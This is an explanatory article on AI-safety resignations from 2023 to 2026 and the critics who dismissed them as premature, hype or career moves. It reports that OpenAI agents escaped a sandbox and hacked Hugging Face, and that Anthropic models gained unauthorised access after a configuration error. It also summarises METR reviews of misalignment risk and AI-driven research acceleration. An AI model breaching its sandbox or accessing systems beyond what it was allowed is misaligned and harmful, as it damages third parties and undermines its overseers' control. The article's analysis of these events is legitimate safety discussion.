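# Dismissals of AI safety resignations as premature alarm, hype or career moves

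## Which resignations were dismissed, and who dismissed them?

Since 2023, a number of researchers have left AI companies and warned the public about the technology, either as they left or soon after. A safety resignation is a departure from an AI company that the person publicly ties to concern about the dangers of AI. Most of these people worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 and makes the Claude models. The warnings reached large audiences and also drew scorn. Some critics replied that the danger is too remote to worry about, some that the warnings are marketing or an organised campaign, and some that people in technology change jobs all the time.

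Most of the warnings concern future systems. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what a person can across most intellectual work, and later superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Those giving the warnings fear that a lab will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to correct or stop it. Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system does the research that produces a more capable one, makes this more urgent because it could leave very little time between a system that people can supervise and one that they cannot.

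### The exits, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades working on neural networks, the technique behind today's large models, left Google in May 2023. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Hinton left so that he could speak freely about risk, and told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He wrote on Twitter at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, which he gave after he left.

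Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He was head of alignment and led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. At the time, developers aligned their models largely by having people rate the models' answers and then training on the ratings. That works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and the team's job was to find methods that would still work when they couldn't.

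OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at that point. The Decoder reported that the company apparently did not keep the promise. Leike wrote in his resignation thread that the team had sometimes had to fight for computing power. The thread's best-known line is "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted Leike as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. They added that the company had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

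Sutskever left the same week. Lichtenberg counts his departure among the safety-motivated ones, but it fits the definition badly. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Eight months later, Nolan (2025) noted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that he had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety.

Friendly farewells from staff leaving OpenAI were hard to interpret because of what the company asked them to sign. AI companies pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or something close to them, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Employees who leave lose any equity that hasn't yet vested, but OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk too. In May 2024, within days of Leike's resignation, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused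 to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He wrote that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the clause, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise bound both sides. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. So if people who left OpenAI before then stayed silent, that is poor evidence that they were content.

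Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI late the previous year, after four years there. He had led safety research and programs for product launches and for more speculative long-term systems. Nolan reported that he left because of the race to build AGI, which he called "a very risky gamble". Adler argued that even a lab that wants to go carefully has competitors that may cut corners to catch up, so every lab speeds up, and the faster they go, the less likely it is that anyone solves alignment in time.

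Two more safety researchers resigned within a week of each other in February 2026, with very different letters. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that the world was in peril. CNN found that he referred to Anthropic only vaguely in his letter and didn't directly say why he was leaving, apart from remarking on how hard it is to let values govern actions. AI was only one of several connected crises that worried him, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work and told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

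In a New York Times essay, Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs on the assumption that it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had said it would label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the revenue to give the company strong reasons to break those rules.

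Both CNN and Tech Brew covered these stories alongside the departures of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, neither of whom cited safety as a reason for leaving. This can make it look as if there were more warnings than there were.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, summarised his complaint that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon said they are "gambling with our lives". He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His post passed 100 million views within days. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million, which partly explains why so much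 of the argument about safety resignations dates from that month.

People who kept their jobs have issued warnings too. Lichtenberg reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

The complaints are too different for one reply to answer them all. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, and the company could have addressed much of his complaint by giving one team more computing power. Hitzig objected to a business decision about a product already in use. Adler and Coxon objected to a race, which no company can end by itself. Hinton was not complaining about a company.

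### The critics

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Leike in May 2024 that it was too early for such urgency. LeCun is a scientist of Hinton's standing, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their research on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that worries about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." (Slashdot, *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). His view rests on doubts about current methods. In a May 2025 interview, he said that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude (transcribed in Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*).

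David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who served as President Trump's AI "czar", has been a powerful ally of the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI faster and under few restrictions. In October 2025, while still in the White House, he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a company it should restrain, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks had left the post by August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported him repeating the charge. Coxon resigned almost eleven months after the original accusation, and in September 2026 Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

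Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and helped to popularise the term, also sees organisation behind Coxon's exit, but he attributes it to effective altruism. This movement seeks the most effective ways to do good, and part of it treats AI catastrophe as a priority. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon belonged to the movement before working at any lab and timed his resignation for effect. He nevertheless says that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

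Hype critics argue that claims about AI's power, including claims of danger, are exaggerated and serve the industry. Jeff Jarvis, a writer on journalism and the media, describes "doomers" in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026) as people who say their own technology could end humanity and conclude that they should have unfettered control of it. Richard Seymour makes a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, and that the talk distracts from harm AI already does. Both arguments apply more readily to an executive with shares to sell than to a researcher who has just quit, so using them to dismiss a resignation requires a further argument.

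Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, calls the extinction scenario absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) and says that a decade of such talk has made the labs richer. But he defended Coxon against attacks on his character and treated him as a credible witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe.

These critics disagree with one another about AI itself. LeCun thinks the labs' method cannot reach human-level intelligence, while Goertzel thinks AGI is worth building and is trying to build it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation, but Jarvis applauded the alliance of safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates that opposed the AI companies in the 2026 midterm elections. According to Sacks, the fear is meant to bring in regulation, while Seymour says it is meant to bring in money.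 An outsider cannot simply treat these objections as cumulative, because some of their premises conflict.

### Three separate claims

Apart from who makes them, the dismissals come down to these:

- The alarm is premature, because superintelligence is too far off, and too unlike present systems, for its control to be an urgent problem.
- The warnings are hype or a campaign, which serves a company's valuation, a company's wish for favourable rules or a movement's political aims.
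- The exits are ordinary turnover or career moves, of the kind that any fast-growing industry produces.

No one as prominent as LeCun or Sacks has pressed the argument that the resignations are normal turnover. It tends to appear as a concession in articles that go on to take the warnings seriously. CNN and Tech Brew both said that job changes are normal in the industry but still saw a real conflict over safety in the February departures.

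Each claim can be true while the others are false. LeCun could be right about the distance to superintelligence even if every person who quit was sincere and lost money by quitting. Superintelligence could be three years away even if activists planned Coxon's announcement. Some of the staff who leave safety teams could have good reason to be afraid even if people leave those teams at the same rate as other teams. The claims can also conflict, since an orchestrated resignation is not ordinary turnover. The charge of prematurity does not apply to Hitzig, whose subject was advertising that OpenAI was already introducing.

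The dismissals are also objections to different steps in the reasoning from a resignation to a danger. The odds one should give a claim after an observation are the odds one gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an outsider puts the odds that a lab is running a grave risk at 1 to 19, or 5%, and thinks a resignation like Coxon's is three times as probable if the lab is running that risk as if it is not. The odds then rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. LeCun's argument, if sound, lowers the starting odds. The charge of hype and the point about turnover leave the starting odds unchanged and imply that the ratio is close to 1, because the person would have left with much the same warning whether or not the danger was real.

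## Was it too early to worry, as Yann LeCun told Jan Leike?

In his resignation thread, Leike wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that they would first need some inkling of how to build "a system smarter than a house cat", and that Leike's urgency showed an "extremely distorted view of reality".

LeCun then compared AI with aviation, in a passage that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces. He imagined someone in 1925 calling it urgent to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that it would have been hard to make long-haul jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet or crossed the Atlantic non-stop. (Alcock and Brown had in fact crossed it non-stop in 1919, but this error doesn't undermine his argument.) Jets are now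 very safe, which LeCun attributed to decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with machines taking years to become as smart as cats and more years to become as smart as people, while developers made them safer along the way. He also warned readers not to mistake a language model's superhuman store of knowledge for intelligence.

He had reasons for choosing a cat. Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview from that October, in which LeCun said that cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. He said that the leading AI models had none of these. Together with his other interviews, this gives an argument in four steps:

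1. Language models lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.
2. Making the models bigger and feeding them more data will not supply what is missing.
3. Engineers cannot make a machine safe until they have a design to work on.
4. So there is no hurry to learn how to control machines smarter than people.

Someone could accept everything LeCun says about language models and still want safety research to start at once, because a different kind of system might reach human-level intelligence or the research might take a long time. The evidence of the past two years also bears differently on the claim that language models will not reach that level and the claim that safety work can wait.

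### What language models can do now

The claim that AI cannot reason now looks wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Even if he is right, the agents still had to turn the method into a complete proof, and it's hard to see how they could have done that without reasoning or planning.

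METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has broader evidence. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

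A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours, and it is little evidence of lasting memory. The figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, where models are strongest. Developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct code or proofs, but they can't so easily reward choosing a good research question. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

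LeCun has since narrowed his claim. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. That exception is big because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. He also said that current systems don't understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need a new kind of AI that anticipates what happens next, as people do. Neither the Navier–Stokes proof nor METR's largely software tasks test these claims, so he may well be right about them.

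But it isn't clear that a system needs a cat's abilities to be dangerous. Cyberattacks and most AI research are done on computers, and a model could become very good at both without understanding how physical objects behave. LeCun's list is a reasonable guide to how far AI is from humanlike intelligence, but a much weaker guide to how far it is from doing serious harm.

The second step, about scaling, is harder to test. LeCun still stands by it. In January 2026 Fortune reported him saying that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach. In the same report Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has commercial reasons to be optimistic, also said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. But the labs are no longer only scaling. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning,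 in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Even if LeCun is right that scale alone won't produce human-level AI, the labs could still reach it by adding other methods to language models.

LeCun is working on the part he says is missing. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave and can predict what an action will do. Language Log describes an earlier system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, from June 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It is still far less capable than a cat. But if the approach succeeds, it will produce the smarter machine that Leike wanted to be ready for, and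 the safety question will be much the same even though the machine isn't a language model.

### Does safety work have to wait for a design?

LeCun's third step has some merit. Nobody in 1925 could have tested a turbojet's blades, and a safety technique that depends on the inner workings of today's language models may be useless on whatever replaces them.

Leike's team, however, was working on a problem that doesn't depend much on the design. People will struggle to judge the work of any system that is much more capable than they are. Researchers can study this problem before such systems exist by using a weak model in place of the human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues, who included Leike and Sutskever, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Although the answers were often wrong, an adjusted training method brought GPT-4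 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was far better than its teacher but well short of what it could do with correct answers. The experiment may not carry over to people supervising a superintelligence, since a small model's mistakes may differ from human ones, but it gave a measurable result on controlling smarter systems without needing a superintelligence to test.

LeCun doesn't wait for a finished design either. In a talk in Paris in February 2025 he said that future systems should be "controllable and safe by design", and he contrasted this with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning, or further training, after the main training. He also wants systems that plan their actions in order to fulfil an objective. Somebody then has to choose the objective and check that the machine's plan serves what people actually wanted, which is the alignment problem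 again. If safety has to be part of the design, the people doing the designing need the safety research first. (In Seoul he seemed more relaxed about fine-tuning, and said that it can keep language models from giving dangerous answers.)

The aviation comparison also leaves out how jets became safe. The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in commercial service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. The authorities grounded the fleet, engineers pressurised a fuselage repeatedly in a water tank until it failed, and later aircraft had stronger cabins. This is the gradual refinement that LeCun has in mind, and it worked because everyone else was still free to investigate after the crashes. LeCun has said that mistakes with AI may likewise hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. Leike and the others who left are worried about a failure that people can't recover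 from, such as losing control of a system that then resists correction. The comparison can't settle whether such a failure is possible, because it holds only if AI accidents will be like plane crashes.

Whether it was too early to worry also depends on how long safety research takes. OpenAI had given Leike's team four years. LeCun forecast that AI would take "years" to match a cat and "more years" to match a person. If the research takes four years, starting two years late does no harm when a dangerous system is ten years off, but it leaves people unprepared when the system is five years off. Nobody knew in May 2024 which it would be, and someone who thought LeCun was 80% likely to be right about the timing still had good reason to fund some of the research immediately. Leike was asking for computing power that OpenAI had already promised.

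### How gradual will progress be?

Waiting makes more sense if AI improves slowly enough for people to notice problems and fix them. LeCun thinks it will, and said in Seoul that AI advances bit by bit in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear. The main reason to doubt this is recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed case on LeCun's side comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is already helping to build better AI but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but building a leading model means balancing many goals. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. One researcher can use three or four well, few can direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone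 could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

Lambert illustrates the point about extra agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does a share *p* of the work *n* times faster and the rest stays at human speed, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times faster. If *p* is 80%, the job goes only five times faster even when AI does its share instantly, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before.

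Lambert applied this to Coxon's warning in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He argued that insiders who expect recursive self-improvement underrate human bottlenecks, and that having been right about AI's progress before doesn't make their next forecast right. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure deserve debate.

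METR has since looked for this friction inside Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

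The doubling alone doesn't show whether Lambert or Cotra is right. By Amdahl's law, research would also go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly but could never do the other half, and it would then get no faster. The absence of visible bottlenecks is better evidence against Lambert, but outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

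Lambert's argument only partly supports LeCun. It suggests a sudden explosion is less likely, but Lambert still thinks AI could meet some looser definitions of AGI. Lambert also expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, whereas the engineers in LeCun's comparison had decades.

### Accidents that LeCun calls preventable

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, or sealed test environment, hacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and similar incidents. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In his view, the agents had done what people asked, and the fault lay with sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many labs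 don't understand cybersecurity.

Other evidence supports him on the cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a configuration error that left a test setup connected to the internet led to four cases of unauthorised access by the company's own models. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who regards superintelligence as science fiction, also blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong.

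This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the incident shows that AI has developed a will of its own or can't be contained, but not to Leike, who had complained two years earlier that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. If better engineering would have prevented the break-in, OpenAI did not do that engineering. People who disagree about extinction can still agree that the labs are careless. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had criticised the labs' cybersecurity that same week, and that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

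It is also not very reassuring that the agents were following instructions, since OpenAI presumably did not want them to attack another company. A system that does its task in a way its developers never intended is a small example of what alignment researchers worry about, and the same behaviour would matter more in a more capable system.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. This was their best guess, from a fairly light review of Anthropic's internal report. It fits LeCun's view that today's systems aren't capable enough to escape human control. But they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They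 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

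## Were the warnings hype or an organised campaign?

People can assess LeCun's argument without knowing anything about Leike, because it is about AI. The charge of hype concerns the motives of the person giving the warning, so the details of each case matter. Critics have made that charge most forcefully against Jacob Coxon.

### What Coxon wrote and who agreed

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but kept racing because they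 expected any rival to act less responsibly.

He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the next line, which said that many executives and senior researchers, if anything, tone down their language in the press. Forlini (2026) complained that he never said what anyone was supposed to do about it. That is a little unfair, because he did offer one line about a ban, though it isn't much of a plan. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon's sixth post said that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

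Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misdeed. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. "Whistleblower" is slightly misleading, since he gave his judgement about where the race was heading and revealed little that outsiders could investigate.

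Several people who still worked at the labs then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to paddo, Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

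This is strong evidence for part of what Coxon said, that fear of extinction is common among Anthropic's researchers, because Hubinger and Marks know what they and their colleagues believe. They don't have the same direct knowledge of whether extinction will happen. They also work in the same place and talk to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Lambert thinks many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch in ways that distort their forecasts, and says his friends outside the labs commonly find that people inside them work with "a religious energy".

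Not all of them endorsed Coxon's verdict on the company, either. The day before his CNN remark, Amodei had published an essay calling for the labs to pace AI development, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about whether Anthropic should keep building.

### Fear as marketing

Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, noted that AI companies have themselves talked about threats to humanity, and that sceptics see this as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. The timing of Coxon's exit invited this suspicion because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June, and Nolan reported that it hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

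Coxon replied that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. According to paddo, the Daily Caller said he arrived in July. If so, he had been there for ten weeks at most and was further from vesting. Axios gave no figure for what he lost, but someone who wanted to get rich by frightening investors would surely have stayed for the shares and posted afterwards.

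He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he isn't financially disinterested. But it is hard to see a marketing motive, because he was at least as critical of OpenAI as of Anthropic, and a ban on improving models would reduce the value of both companies. The Next Web reported that he was leaving the industry, which also means giving up whatever another lab would have paid him.

A critic who sees the warnings as hype could argue that even an attack on the company advertises its product, since nobody bothers to denounce a weak technology. The attack may have that effect, but this doesn't show that Coxon intended it, because the same argument would make any warning count as marketing, including a true one.

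One testable implication of the marketing charge is that the companies should sound more frightened in public than they are in private. Coxon said they are more frightened in private, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But outsiders can't hear those private conversations, and senior staff also tend to own the most shares, so a suspicious reader could take Marks's remark as evidence for or against the charge.

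A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, is better evidence because it was done before ChatGPT came out and covered the field at large rather than only the staff of a few labs. The typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question specified losing control of advanced AI as the cause. The survey doesn't support Hubinger's 10%, which is for the next decade, because its questions set no deadline. But it shows that the worry was already common among researchers who weren't promoting a trillion-dollar share sale.

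The charge has more force against executives. Jeff Jarvis mocks "doomers" who want to keep control of the technology they fear, whereas Coxon wrote that the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service). Amodei fits Jarvis's description better, because his essay left Anthropic to set its own pace, although it also invited outside evaluators to watch. He benefits if investors and customers see Anthropic as both the most powerful lab and the most responsible one. That is a good reason to discount his warnings somewhat, but it has little bearing on a researcher who left without his shares.

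### Fear as a route to favourable rules

A different charge is that fear serves regulatory capture. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out the reasoning: public worry leads to regulation, the leading labs influence the rules, and experimenting with new models becomes so expensive that the labs never face real competition. This is possible. If a law made every developer spend, say, $50 million a year on audits, a company worth nearly $2 trillion could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to close.

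David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, and a month later he blamed philanthropists. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks said a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

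The donations are real, but they didn't all pay for publicity. Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funds technical alignment research. As evidence that the money had changed minds, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If the donations had caused the public's fear of AI, one would expect people to share the donors' fear of extinction.

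Sacks made the charge against Coxon at a politically convenient time. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two days later Hallas reported Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Trump soon softened his position. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

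Sacks is right that Anthropic spends money on politics. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) found that the company was the largest campaign contributor to Jay Obernolte and the second largest to Ted Lieu. Both congressmen introduced AI bills in July 2026. The figures come from OpenSecrets, whose totals for a company include donations by its employees. Wang also reported that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which supplies most of the money for a political action committee. Anyone assessing a bill that Anthropic supports should check whether a smaller company could afford to comply with it.

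Coxon's proposal fits this theory poorly. A ban on improving models would have stopped Anthropic's main product from getting better just as the company prepared to raise money from the public. A ban that froze every lab's progress might help the leading labs a little by preserving their lead, but one that applied only to the most capable models would let rivals catch up. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would not suit the labs either.

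Sacks has a financial stake too. His venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, invests in young technology companies, and such investors can lose money when regulation makes AI more expensive to build. If Anthropic's interest in regulation is a reason to distrust its warnings, Sacks's interest in avoiding it is an equally good reason to distrust his dismissal of them.

### Did a network stage the exit?

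Ben Goertzel makes the most detailed case that Coxon's resignation was a planned operation. He says that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coxon began working on large language models only after that. Goertzel connects this history with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that for years advised young people to take jobs at the leading labs and change them from within. After resigning, Coxon told TIME that he hoped to explain the coming years of AI to the public, in a similar way to Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

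Public records could confirm the scholarship more easily than the other parts of this account, but so far they confirm only the background. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists Moskovitz as a director and states that the foundation made grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. The programme also existed. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* reproduces an Open Philanthropy entry from February 2022 for about $4.8 million over two years to support early-career people whose work or study related to the long-term future. That entry doesn't name the recipients. The claim that Coxon was one comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, and Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip".

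If the award is genuine, it was about 0.4% of the programme's money and went to Coxon four years before he resigned, when he was not yet working at a lab. It would be decent evidence that he already cared about the long-term future in 2022, but not that anyone paid him to quit in 2026.

Goertzel mainly objects that the public heard about a programmer who became alarmed by his own work, when Coxon had held these views all along. That is a fair correction to some of the coverage. Fortune ran the Associated Press report under a headline saying that Coxon quit "in alarm at what he saw". But Coxon was open with TIME about his plans for advocacy, and holding a belief for years does not suggest that it is insincere.

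The evidence of coordination with the press is firmer. Lambert says Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting. The story appeared 18 minutes before his thread, according to paddo, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo's interview with the popular podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had also told safety advocates in group chats and asked them to spread the word. Whether Coxon had professional public relations help is unconfirmed.

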